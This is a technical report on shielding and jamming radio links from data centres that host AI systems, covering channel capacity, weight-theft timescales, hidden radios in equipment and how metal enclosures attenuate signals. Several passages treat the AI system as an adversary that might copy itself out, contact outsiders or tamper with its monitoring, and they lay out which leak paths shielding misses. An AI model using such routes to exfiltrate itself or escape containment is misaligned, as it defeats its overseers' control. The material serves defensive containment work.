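# Jamming and shielding against wireless communication from AI systems

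## Basic terms: radio links, isolation and three kinds of adversary

Jamming and shielding are two ways to cut radio links between a computer and the outside world. Shielding weakens a signal by putting conductive material in its path, usually a metal room, rack or box called a shielded enclosure or Faraday cage. Jamming leaves the signal at full strength but uses a transmitter, called a jammer, to send out noise so that a receiver can no longer decode it. Armies and intelligence agencies have used both methods for decades. This report covers their use around computers that run sensitive artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

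Such a computer may already have an air gap, meaning it has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks. Confirming this requires an accurate inventory of the hardware. A server may contain a wireless card that nobody removed, a visitor may leave a small transmitter behind a panel, or a supplier may hide one inside a component. All working electronics also give off a little radio energy. Any of these could become a covert channel, a path that carries data although nobody meant or permitted it to. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, also lists power cables, cooling water, optical fibre and sound as possible paths, none of which a radio jammer blocks.

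### Frequency, bandwidth and the decibel

A radio wave is an oscillating electric and magnetic field that travels at the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. Its frequency is the number of oscillations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Its wavelength is the distance it travels during one oscillation, which equals the speed of light divided by the frequency. Wi-Fi at 2.4 gigahertz (2.4 billion hertz) has a wavelength of 12.5 centimetres, while a wave at the 60 Hz of American mains power would be 5,000 kilometres long. Wavelength matters for containment because it determines how large an aerial must be to work efficiently and how large a gap in a metal wall can be before waves pass through it freely.

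A signal that carries data spreads over a range of frequencies, and its bandwidth is the width of that range. For example, a signal between 2.400 and 2.420 GHz has a bandwidth of 20 megahertz (MHz). In everyday speech, "bandwidth" means data rate. Engineers distinguish the two, but bandwidth affects data rate because it limits how many separate pulses a sender can get through each second. A channel that lies entirely below 1,000 Hz cannot have more than 1,000 Hz of bandwidth, so it will be slow unless the signal is enormously stronger than the noise. This helps anyone building a metal room to block signals, because the magnetic fields that get through metal walls are low-frequency, as MIRI points out.

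Radio power varies so widely that a receiver may work with less than a trillionth of the power that left the transmitter. Engineers therefore express the ratio between two powers in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Ten decibels is a factor of 10, 20 dB a factor of 100, 60 dB a factor of one million, and 3 dB very nearly a factor of 2. Negative values mean a ratio below one. Successive losses in decibels add, so if distance takes 50 dB off a signal and a wall takes off another 40 dB, the receiver gets 90 dB less power than the transmitter sent.

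The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) determines whether the receiver can use the remaining signal. It is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver divided by the power of noise and interference there. Some noise is always present because every warm conductor produces it, and nearby electronics add more.

### One ratio, two ways to lower it

In the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon, building on earlier work by Ralph Hartley, worked out how much data a noisy channel can carry. The result is the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

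C = B log2(1 + SNR)

C is the channel capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is expressed as a plain ratio, not in decibels. Good enough coding can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below C, but not above it. Real equipment falls short of this limit, so a defender who uses C to estimate a link's data rate will overestimate it, which is the safer error.

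If a hidden transmitter has 1 MHz of bandwidth and its signal reaches a receiver at 20 dB above the noise, a ratio of 100, the link's capacity is 1,000,000 × log2(101), or about 6.7 million bits per second. An AI model with 70 billion weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), stored at one byte each, takes up 560 billion bits. Sending them at that rate would take about 23 hours.

A metal wall that takes 50 dB off the signal lowers the SNR to −30 dB, a ratio of one thousandth, and the capacity to about 1,440 bits per second. The same transfer then takes twelve years. Raising the noise at the receiver by 50 dB instead would have the same effect, as would combining 30 dB of shielding with 20 dB of added noise. This is because shielding reduces the signal, jamming raises the noise, and capacity depends only on the ratio of the two.

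| SNR at the receiver | As a plain ratio | Capacity of a 1 MHz channel | Time to move 70 billion one-byte weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 6.7 million bit/s | 23 hours |
| 10 dB | 10 | 3.5 million bit/s | 45 hours |
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 million bit/s | 6.5 days |
| −10 dB | 0.1 | 138,000 bit/s | 47 days |
| −20 dB | 0.01 | 14,400 bit/s | 15 months |
| −30 dB | 0.001 | 1,440 bit/s | 12 years |

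While the signal is stronger than the noise, each 10 dB of loss reduces the data rate fairly little, but once the signal is well below the noise, each further 10 dB cuts the rate tenfold. A partial defence against a strong link can therefore leave much of its capacity intact. If the signal starts 60 dB above the noise, a wall that blocks 99.99% of its power (40 dB) reduces the capacity of the same channel from about 20 million bits per second to 6.7 million, a third of the original rate.

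Capacity also never reaches zero. Satellite navigation signals typically arrive far below the noise, and receivers still extract a slow data stream from them. A defender therefore has to decide what data rate is slow enough. MIRI works backwards from a chosen rate and calculates that limiting a full gigahertz of bandwidth to 1,000 bits per second takes an SNR of about −62 dB. At that level, spreading the signal over more bandwidth does not help the sender. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity depends on total signal power divided by noise power per hertz, and doubling the bandwidth changes neither.

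Walls and jammers are not always interchangeable, because the noise has to reach the hostile receiver. If the jammer and transmitter are inside the same metal box and the receiver is outside, the wall weakens the noise as much as the signal. The decibels from shielding and jamming then no longer add, and the receiver faces roughly the larger of the two handicaps. A receiver that knows the jamming waveform can also subtract it, so MIRI specifies noise that the attacker cannot predict.

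### Who is trying to communicate

How far a defence must reduce a link's capacity depends on who wants to use it and for what. Three cases recur in discussions of AI systems, and a defence that is more than enough for one can be useless for another.

The most familiar adversary is an outside thief, or an insider, who wants a copy of the weights. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expected a laboratory with a working prototype of a human-level system to attract espionage. They also considered an employee who releases the system on purpose for ideological reasons. The thief needs only a one-way link and one successful copy to have the model, but the file is large. MIRI calculates that sending the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years. Slowing the link, even without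 blocking it, is therefore a real defence against bulk theft by radio. It gives little protection to small secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key crosses even the 1,440-bit-per-second link in about a fifth of a second. It also does not stop an insider who can carry the weights out on a storage drive.

The AI system itself is a less familiar adversary. A system under test or in training might open an unauthorised link to copy itself elsewhere, reach a person or operate outside machines. To copy itself, it would have to move the same weights the thief wants, so the same transfer-time calculation applies. A message would be much faster to send: a page of 3,000 characters would pass over the 1,440-bit-per-second link in about 17 seconds. Inward traffic may matter as much as outward traffic, because a system acting through outside people or machines needs their replies. However, software cannot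 carry a transmitter into the building, so it would need to use hardware already there or get human help, and a person or device outside would have to be listening.

Babcock and colleagues mentioned speculation that such a system could turn non-radio components into radios, and conceded that this may seem unlikely. They were more troubled by ordinary software. They checked major products that isolate one program from the rest of a computer, and every one had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. They also observed that physical disconnection does not stop a system from tampering with its tests, its monitoring or the hardware it runs on, a limitation that a metal room shares.

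The third kind of adversary is the data centre's owner. Suppose that states agree to limit what AI chips may do and send inspectors to check. The inspectors install monitors on the data centre's cables, so an owner who wants to run forbidden computations has to route data around them. MIRI treats this owner as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that accepts monitoring but cheats where it is unlikely to be caught. The owner may be a state that can hide hardware from trained inspectors, but it still has to move a lot of data. Large models are usually trained on many machines that process different portions of the data and keep exchanging updates, and a few thousand bits per second is useless for this. MIRI judges that rate "borderline useless" for secretly running a finished model across several machines.

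Detection also matters more here, because an owner whom inspectors catch once has lost, whereas discovering a theft of weights does not bring them back. MIRI concludes that the defence can have the advantage in a guarded facility, provided that it tolerates a leak of single-digit kilobits per second. The author describes this as an expectation after a three-week research sprint, and nobody has yet attacked a prototype. A leak of that size may be tolerable in the treaty case, but a laboratory worried about short messages from its own AI system would need a stricter limit.

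### From cipher machines to AI boxes

The concern with unintended radio signals began with cipher machines. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs was testing a device that encrypted teletype messages for the US military when he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. The story comes from *TEMPEST*, a secret history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which declassified it in 2008. A press report circulated at the time by the mailing list Information Security News dates the history to 1972. TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for the problem of compromising emissions. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that the effect mattered in the field, so Bell engineers recorded signals for an hour from about 80 feet away from its cipher centre on Varick Street in New York. Three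 or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell Labs proposed three remedies: shielding, filtering (for signals that escape along cables) and masking, which meant covering the telltale signal with others. The Signal Corps rejected the modified machine because its enclosure trapped heat, hampered maintenance and put the controls out of reach. It told commanders to guard a zone about 100 feet across and did nothing more. After the CIA rediscovered the leak in 1951, a new policy gave signals-intelligence sites three options: control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their emissions blurred together, or obtain a waiver. NSA admits that the 200 feet was "quite arbitrary", the most that the majority of stations could reasonably guard. Running ten teletypewriters at once was an early form of the jamming that a server room might use.

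The idea of confining an AI system has a separate origin. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then discussed physical containment. Summarising the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher wrote that an AI could easily generate radio waves inside its own processors, and that "a Faraday Cage might do the trick". Babcock and colleagues later treated physical isolation as only one layer among several. All of these writers were reasoning about hypothetical machines, and none measured a radio link. OpenAI now applies part of the idea by training its most advanced models without internet access, according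 to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, but this restricts network access and involves no barrier to radio.

Danaher's "easily" rests on at most one experiment, which is often retold. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reported on an automated search for electronic circuits. A computer running an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many random designs, wired ten transistors together through a board of programmable switches and scored each physical circuit on its output. The goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady tone of its own. Half of the twenty runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and the experimenters found that these were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The board had no aerial,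 but its copper tracks served as one. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes that Bostrom alludes to the episode.

The result shows that a parts list is not enough to tell what signals a piece of hardware can pick up, and that a blind search can find a use its designers never considered. It is weak evidence that an AI system could get out of a data centre by radio. The circuit only received a signal and did not transmit or decode anything. The search could also rewire its hardware freely, which software on an ordinary server cannot do. Bird and Layzell's scoring rule helped too, because it rewarded a strong output even when that output was only noise. They chose this rule because the search never got started without it.

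## Where wireless channels in a data centre come from, and how much they could carry

The fastest radio links out of a data centre are usually ones its operator paid for. Devices that staff carry in and radios that suppliers fail to declare can be nearly as fast. Stray emissions from hardware without a radio mostly carry data more slowly, but removing a part does not eliminate them.

### Radios that the operator installed

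A large data centre normally has at least two networks. One carries the computing work, and a separate management, or "out-of-band", network lets administrators restart or repair machines when the first one fails. Some operators attach a cellular modem to the management network so that they can still connect when the building's own lines are down, which means the site has no air gap. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, names management networks as one route by which a thief could take out model weights.

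Bastille's *The Air Gap Is an Illusion* (2025) adds temperature sensors, ventilation controls, smart lighting and door locks, which often communicate by radio, as well as the private 4G and 5G networks that some companies run on their premises. Bastille sells radio-monitoring equipment, and the paper describes no actual theft, so its list is useful as a checklist but not as evidence of how often anyone exploits these devices.

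Installed radios differ widely in speed. Wi-Fi and private 5G can carry hundreds of millions of bits per second, and at 100 million, sending out the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about an hour and a half. Zigbee, a low-power standard common in building sensors, has a nominal rate of 250,000 bits per second, at which the same transfer would take 26 days. An operator who removes every Wi-Fi card but leaves Zigbee thermostats in place may still have a link that could carry a model out within a month, if an attacker can get data from the servers to a thermostat and has a receiver nearby. Installed radios matter most when the AI system itself is the adversary, since it cannot bring its own.

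### Devices that people carry in

Staff bring in phones, headphones and wireless keyboards, mostly without thinking about it, and a malicious insider could plant a small modem. A phone on a public network can often upload 10 million bits per second, enough to send the 70-billion-parameter model in about 16 hours. But a phone in a technician's pocket has no connection to the servers unless someone plugs it into one or a server has a working radio.

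Access is easier in shared buildings. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation, in which several companies rent racks under one roof, accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of computing capacity. Short-term contractors constantly swap servers at these sites, and Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a device or substitute an altered part. They describe no case in which this happened to an AI developer.

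Colocation also puts a potential receiver in the next rack, within inches of the target, where a guarded fence gives no protection. A radio wave spreading freely loses 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, so a receiver one metre away gets 40 dB more signal than one 100 metres away, or 10,000 times the power.

### Undocumented radios inside delivered equipment

The best-known claim of this kind concerns power inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story TechCentral carried as *Rogue communication devices allegedly found in Chinese inverters*, that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of its two unnamed sources said that some batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices,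 including cellular radios. Utilities typically put a firewall between an inverter and the internet, but a separate radio would bypass the firewall, just as it would bypass an air gap.

The sources did not name any manufacturers or say how many devices were found, and Reuters could not establish how many units the experts had opened. The US energy department said that undeclared functions might have no malicious purpose and that manufacturers' documentation was a known problem. The Chinese embassy objected to what it called distortion and smearing.

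That August, the US Federal Highway Administration warned road agencies about undocumented cellular radios in foreign inverters and battery systems. The warning appeared to confirm the May story, but it may have drawn partly on that story. The agency's parent department said the warning summarised "public and unclassified reporting", according to Reuters' *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The warning also cited national-level assessments of the risk.

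In the May story, Uri Sadot, then a security manager at the Israeli inverter maker SolarEdge, warned of catastrophe if someone seized control of enough home inverters. But months later Sadot, who by then ran the security firm SolarDefend, told the trade publication pv magazine that nobody had published a documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit radio, and that the burden of proof "has not yet been met". He added that a manufacturer would not need a hidden radio, because smaller inverters already accept remote servicing over the internet.

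The strongest counter-evidence came in January 2026. The pv magazine article *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reported that the energy department's national laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the documentation. The department judged both discrepancies unintentional and not malicious, explaining that documents often list only the communication features that the maker has activated. A Danish trade group had found unexplained components in imported energy equipment, but it had ruled out any link to the American reports.

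This is decent evidence that undocumented radios exist, but poor evidence that anyone planted them on purpose. But 30 units is a small sample. If one inverter in a hundred had a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would include none 74% of the time. Even if the department's innocent explanation is right, the radios are still a concern for someone isolating an AI system, because software may be able to switch on a radio that the maker left dormant.

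On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-produced inverters on its Covered List, which bars new models from getting the authorisation that radio-emitting products need. The official reasons were that foreign firms might use remote connections to shut inverters down or extract data, whether or not the inverters contained hidden radios. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters And Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), expected the ban to affect data centres, which use inverters in their battery backup.

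Three weeks later the FCC narrowed the listing to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and sometimes feed it. The Department of War had concluded that inverters that cannot connect to the grid posed only local risks, which people on site could generally manage. The narrower listing may be reasonable for protecting the grid, but it does not remove the local risk that a radio in the backup power supply poses to the operator of an isolated AI cluster.

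Official records are of limited help in checking which radios a product contains. Bonner (2026), in *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters*, reports that before the US banned foreign inverters, manufacturers had voluntarily sought authorisation for the radio components in inverters but not for the complete products, so a buyer cannot simply look up which inverter contains which radio. FCC rules in force since 13 October 2026 also bar some products because of the chips inside them, but Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger this ban.

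In a case much closer to AI, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (August 2025) reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling to China. Five people in the server supply chain told Reuters they knew of the practice, but not who installed the trackers or at what point on the route. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, adds that some were inside the servers. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that some were as large as a smartphone.

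These sources were also unnamed, though there were more of them. If they are right, a state can get a transmitter into a delivery of AI hardware without telling the recipient. Stealing a model would be harder. A tracker only has to report its position, but a device meant to send out weights would also need a connection to the server's data and enough power to keep transmitting.

### Emissions from hardware without a radio

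Researchers have used receivers to decode data from the emissions of ordinary computers. The rates in MIRI's survey range from a few bits to a few hundred thousand bits per second, with the fastest at very short range. It is unclear how well these results apply to racks of AI chips. IAPS judges current AI hardware "likely poorly defended" against attackers who measure its emissions, and says proprietary designs make the hardware hard for independent researchers to study.

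Most of these channels are slower than a purpose-built radio, but they need no smuggled parts, so an inspector looking for hidden hardware would find nothing. MIRI therefore expects that a defender short of time would deal with signals on power lines and radio emissions from standard components before searching for exotic implants.

### How long a leak takes

The table gives transfer times, assuming one byte per parameter and an uninterrupted link. The bottom row uses a rate similar to those at which low-frequency magnetic signals have passed through metal.

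| Data rate | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | 1 megabyte of source code | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.6 hours | 22 hours | under 0.1 s | under 0.01 s |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6.5 days | 93 days | 8 s | under 0.01 s |
| 100 kbit/s | 65 days | 2.5 years | 80 s | under 0.01 s |
| 5 kbit/s | 3.5 years | 51 years | 27 minutes | 0.05 s |
| 1 kbit/s | 18 years | 250 years | 2.2 hours | 0.3 s |
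| 40 bit/s | 440 years | 6,300 years | 2.3 days | 6 s |

A limit of a few kilobits per second therefore protects the weights of a large model and very little else. IAPS makes the related point that an employee can memorise an algorithm or describe it over the phone, but nobody can do that with a terabyte of weights, the size of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. A steady 5 kbit/s carries 54 megabytes a day, which is plenty for source code, research notes and passwords. Incoming commands are just as hard to stop, since a 100-character instruction takes only 20 seconds to send at 40 bit/s.

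The same limit rules out ordinary distributed training, because each update the machines exchange can be as large as the model itself. For 70 billion one-byte values, one exchange at 5 kbit/s would take three and a half years, and training takes many thousands of steps. MIRI cautions that an attacker could train with far less bandwidth than normal, with a moderate loss of efficiency. If each update were compressed a hundredfold, an exchange would still take 13 days, so the margin is wide, though it depends on how far such methods improve.

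Even a slow covert link could be enough for using a finished model. MIRI notes that one modern rack has enough fast memory for more than two copies of even the largest current models. If a forbidden model fits inside one rack, only questions and answers have to cross the link. At 5 kbit/s, the link can carry about 600 characters of plain text per second, which is faster than anyone reads. That limit would prevent a secret commercial service with many users, but a few officials could still use the model as a secret adviser.

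### Compression, parallel links and patience

The transfer times for models in the table are shorter if the thief accepts a less exact copy. Developers often run models at four bits per parameter with a modest loss of quality. Copying a model at that precision would halve the times, so the 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.8 years at 5 kbit/s. At two bits, it would take about 11 months, with a greater loss of quality. If the secret model is a public one plus an add-on of 100 million parameters, a common way of adapting models, the thief needs only the add-on, which takes less than two days to send at 5 kbit/s.

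Using many links in parallel can speed up the theft of a model more than compression can. MIRI's clearest example uses power cables rather than radio, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Commercial filters have to let low frequencies through, and MIRI calculates that this could leave 10 to 67 kbit/s on each cable if the defender adds no noise. A group of eight AI racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s. At the upper rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would take a day and a half to send out.

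The data rates of radio transmitters add up in a similar way. When signals are far below the noise, the amount of data they can carry is proportional to their total power, so ten equal transmitters can send ten times as much as one, even in the same frequency band. A hundred racks that each leak 5 kbit/s leak 500 kbit/s together, which is enough to send the same model's weights in 13 days. A kilobit limit protects weights only if it applies to the whole site, or to everything a thief could combine.

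Waiting is less useful to someone stealing a large model over a slow link. The transmitter would have to run unnoticed for years, and the operator would have to keep both the hardware and the model unchanged, since pieces from two versions may not fit together. By the end the model would probably be out of date. A slow link can still leak small secrets such as encryption keys, because even one bit per second adds up to more than three pages of text a day. An operator who fears that kind of leak should replace keys often and not rely on the link being slow.

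### The signal-to-noise ratio that a target implies

A defender who has chosen a maximum rate can find the matching signal-to-noise ratio by rearranging the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

SNR = 2^(C/B) − 1

When C is much smaller than B, the SNR is very nearly 0.69 × C/B. For 1 kbit/s over 1 GHz of bandwidth, C/B is one millionth, so the SNR is about 0.0000007, the −62 dB mentioned earlier.

| Maximum rate | SNR over 1 MHz | SNR over 1 GHz |
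|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 0 dB | −32 dB |
| 5 kbit/s | −25 dB | −55 dB |
| 1 kbit/s | −32 dB | −62 dB |
| 40 bit/s | −46 dB | −76 dB |

The data rate that an SNR target allows depends on the bandwidth. At −32 dB, a link can carry 1 kbit/s over 1 MHz or 1 Mbit/s over 1 GHz, so sending the trillion-parameter model would take 250 years over the narrower band and 93 days over the wider one. A target of −62 dB over 1 GHz allows the same received signal power as −32 dB over 1 MHz, because the wider band lets in 30 dB more noise.

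The shielding or jamming needed to limit a link to a target data rate depends on the transmitter's power and the receiver's position. Suppose a hidden transmitter sends 100 milliwatts, roughly the power of a Wi-Fi device, at 2.4 GHz to a receiver 100 metres away, with open air between them and only the unavoidable thermal noise. The link drops to 1 kbit/s when the signal arrives about 166 dB weaker than it was sent. Distance provides 80 dB of that. Walls and added noise have to supply the other 86 dB, or 106 dB if the receiver has an aerial that strengthens the signal by 20 dB. If the receiver is one metre away with a plain aerial, they have to supply 126 dB.

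Stray emissions are usually far weaker than signals from a planted transmitter. If a server radiated a billionth of a watt in a decodable form, the same calculation for a plain aerial 100 metres away would give a shielding requirement of only about 6 dB. An enclosure that is ample for stray emissions can therefore fall 80 dB short against a planted transmitter.

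## How a metal enclosure blocks radio waves

When a radio wave reaches a sheet of metal, its electric field pushes the free electrons near the surface back and forth. This current radiates a second wave, which travels back towards the source as a reflection in front of the sheet and cancels most of the original wave inside the metal. The remainder drives weaker currents deeper in the metal and loses energy as heat, and whatever is left comes out of the far side.

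Shielding effectiveness (SE) is the number of decibels that an enclosure takes off a signal at a stated frequency. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a handbook from the US Navy's construction command, defines it as

SE = 10 log10(P1/P2)

where P1 is the power that arrives without the shield and P2 is the power that gets through with the shield in place. A figure without a frequency means little, because the same sheet can take off more than 100 dB at one frequency and almost nothing at another.

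### Reflection, absorption and internal bounces

In Compliance Magazine, an engineering trade publication, traces the standard shielding equations to a 1943 textbook by Sergei Schelkunoff. They split shielding effectiveness into three parts:

SE = R + A + B

R is the loss from reflection at the two faces of the sheet, A is the loss from absorption inside it, and B is a correction for waves that bounce between the faces. (This B has nothing to do with bandwidth.)

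Reflection depends on wave impedance, the ratio of a wave's electric field to its magnetic field, measured in ohms. A radio wave far from its source has an impedance of 377 ohms in air. In copper at 1 MHz the figure is about 0.00037 ohms, and this huge mismatch turns most of the wave back. Clemson University gives the loss for a thick sheet as

R = 20 log10(impedance in air / (4 × impedance in metal))

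which comes to 108 dB for copper at 1 MHz. The thickness of the sheet does not appear in the formula. The impedance of metal rises with frequency, so reflection becomes weaker: for copper it falls from 150 dB at 60 Hz to 68 dB at 10 GHz. Those two values come from *MIL-HDBK-419A*, the US military's handbook on grounding and shielding. It dates from 1987, but NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), a current specification for shielded buildings, still refers designers to it.

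Absorption works the other way and improves with frequency. Inside a metal, the field weakens by the same proportion over each equal step of distance. The skin depth, δ, is the distance over which it falls to about 37% of its starting strength:

δ = √(2 / (ωμσ))

Here ω is the frequency multiplied by 2π, σ is the metal's electrical conductivity, and μ is its permeability, which expresses how strongly the material concentrates a magnetic field. Each skin depth takes off 8.69 dB, so a wall of thickness t absorbs

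A = 8.69 t/δ decibels

Doubling a wall's thickness doubles its absorption in decibels. Quadrupling the frequency has the same effect because it halves the skin depth.

The correction B matters only in thin walls, where a wave can cross the metal many times before it fades, and some of it escapes on each crossing. For example, *MIL-HDBK-419A* calculates the shielding of a copper film about 0.1 micrometres thick. At 1 MHz, reflection alone would give 109 dB and absorption adds almost nothing, but the internal bounces reduce the total by 47 dB, to 62 dB. At 1 GHz, the three terms have quite different values, but the total is again 62 dB. Engineers leave B out once a wall absorbs more than about 10 dB per crossing.

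### Steel at 800 MHz and copper at 60 Hz

MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at roughly 7 micrometres at 800 MHz, which is in the range mobile phones use. One millimetre of steel is about 140 skin depths thick, so at 8.69 dB per skin depth it absorbs more than 1,200 dB. A tenth of a millimetre would absorb over 120 dB, before counting reflection.

*MIL-HDBK-419A* gives a far higher figure of 12,110 dB for a millimetre of iron at 1 GHz. Most of the difference arises because the handbook assumes that iron is still 50 times as permeable as air at this frequency, while MIRI's skin depth implies that steel is hardly more permeable than air. The disagreement makes no practical difference. A 100-milliwatt transmitter at 800 MHz sends out about 2 × 10^23 photons, the smallest packets of radio energy, every second, and a loss of 410 dB would let through about one photon in the age of the universe.

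At 60 Hz, by contrast, the skin depth of copper is 8.5 millimetres, so a one-millimetre sheet is only about an eighth of a skin depth thick. It absorbs 1 dB, or about a fifth of the power.

### Why slow magnetic fields get through

The 150 dB of reflection at 60 Hz applies only to a wave far from its source, so it may not make up for copper's poor absorption. Within a distance of the wavelength divided by 2π, called the near field, the electric and magnetic fields have not yet settled into their usual ratio. The near field of a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal ends 2 centimetres from the source. At 60 Hz it extends about 800 kilometres, so an enclosure is in the near field of every 60 Hz source in or around its building.

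Near a loop of current, such as a coil or a pair of power cables, the field is mostly magnetic. Its low impedance is much closer to that of metal, so a wall reflects far less of it. For a loop 30 centimetres away, *MIL-HDBK-419A* calculates that copper's reflection loss at 60 Hz drops from 150 dB to 22 dB, and that iron reflects practically nothing. With the correction for reflections inside the metal, one millimetre of copper weakens the field by about 12 dB in total. Even thin sheet metal reflects low-frequency electric fields well, because their impedance is high.

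The handbook's calculated totals for a 60 Hz magnetic field show how much metal it takes to stop one:

| Thickness | Copper | Iron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 mm | 0.2 dB | 0.4 dB |
| 0.25 mm | 3.5 dB | 3.2 dB |
| 7.6 mm | 30 dB | 99 dB |

An ordinary metal room therefore lets through slowly changing magnetic fields, which cannot carry much data. In a 2019 experiment cited by MIRI, Guo and Sun measured the magnetic field that passed through one centimetre of copper. Its strength was about the same at all frequencies below 200 Hz, and it had disappeared by 100 kHz, where that much copper should absorb more than 400 dB. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a band 200 Hz wide carries at most about 1,330 bits per second when the signal is 20 dB above the noise. The usable band extends somewhat above 200 Hz, but the signal fades quickly there. None of the demonstrated channels through metal that MIRI lists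 exceeded 100 bits per second.

MIRI's plan includes no defence against this leak, because the leak falls within the few kilobits per second that the plan tolerates. An operator who needs a stricter limit has to weaken the fields.

### Thicker walls, special alloys and distance

Thick steel is the simplest remedy. MIRI's proposed enclosure for eight racks of AI chips has 68 square metres of wall, which in one-millimetre steel weighs about 534 kilograms and costs $310 to $445 as raw material. Walls of 7.6 millimetres would weigh about four tonnes and cost roughly $2,400 to $3,400 at the same prices, excluding cutting and welding. That is a small cost compared with the racks, which MIRI values at $4 million each, but the floor has to bear the load. The 99 dB figure in the table is also based on a permeability 1,000 times that of air. Absorption depends on the square root of permeability, so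 steel with a fifth of that permeability would provide only about 45 dB.

A magnetic field passes more easily through high-permeability alloys such as mu-metal than through air, so it runs through the wall and around the room instead of across it. This shields even against constant fields, which copper does not stop at all. *MIL-HDBK-419A* lists one alloy with a permeability of 20,000 in weak fields and 80,000 in somewhat stronger ones. In measurements on several such alloys, the shielding declined as the frequency fell, then levelled off below about 1 kHz.

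These alloys are awkward to build with. In a strong field they saturate, meaning they cannot concentrate any more of it, and the excess passes through. Designers who expect strong fields can add an outer layer of a less permeable metal that saturates at a higher field strength. Bending, machining, suddenly heating or dropping a sheet can also spoil its permeability. To restore it, the maker has to heat the metal to about 1,100 °C for two hours and let it cool slowly. This is manageable for a box around one instrument but difficult for a room.

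Keeping receivers at a distance may be cheaper than shielding with either metal. Close to the source, the magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, according to NAVFAC. At ten times the distance, the field has a thousandth of the strength and a millionth of the power, a loss of 60 dB. A radio wave spreading freely would lose 20 dB. If guards can keep every possible receiver 10 metres away instead of one metre, they weaken the signal more than a 7.6-millimetre copper wall would at 60 Hz.

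### Sheet, foil, mesh, paint and glass

*MIL-HDBK-419A* reports how well several materials blocked radio waves from a distant source. Solid metal worked well even when very thin. At frequencies up to 10 MHz, copper 0.06 millimetres thick weakened the waves by 106 to 114 dB, aluminium twice as thick by 107 to 118 dB, and steel 0.11 millimetres thick by 99 to 105 dB. These differences are too small to matter much to a builder.

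Mesh blocks radio waves less effectively as the frequency rises, because the holes become larger relative to the wavelength. A fine copper mesh with 22 wires to the inch reduced signals by 118 dB at 200 kHz, 100 dB at 5 MHz and 80 dB at 100 MHz. If the decline continued at a similar rate, the mesh would provide 50 to 60 dB at 2.4 GHz, where many hidden transmitters would operate. Mesh was also less effective against magnetic fields, reducing them by 31 dB at 85 kHz and 43 dB at 1 MHz.

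Conductive paint and coated glass behave like the thin copper film described earlier. Their shielding against a distant source depends mainly on sheet resistance, which is the electrical resistance across a square of the coating and is the same for a square of any size. If that resistance is S ohms, the shielding is

SE = 20 log10(1 + 377/(2S))

For the 0.1-micrometre copper film, this formula gives 61 dB, close to the handbook's 62. A paint with a sheet resistance of 1 ohm would provide 46 dB, and one with 10 ohms, 26 dB. The handbook describes glass with silver coatings of 50 and 200 ohms, for which the formula gives 14 dB and 6 dB. More silver improves the shielding but lets less light through.

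| Material | Shielding against a distant source | Effect of higher frequency | Cost and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel sheet, 0.11 mm | 99–105 dB, measured up to 10 MHz | Improves in theory | Raw steel 1 mm thick costs about $5–7 per square metre; cutting and welding cost more |
| Copper foil, 0.06 mm | 106–114 dB, measured up to 10 MHz | Improves in theory | Suits existing rooms; tears easily |
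| Fine copper mesh | 118 dB at 200 kHz, 80 dB at 100 MHz, measured | Gets worse | Cheap and lets air through; weak at Wi-Fi frequencies |
| Conductive paint, 1–10 ohms | 26–46 dB, calculated | Little change | Easy to apply; needs an unbroken coat |
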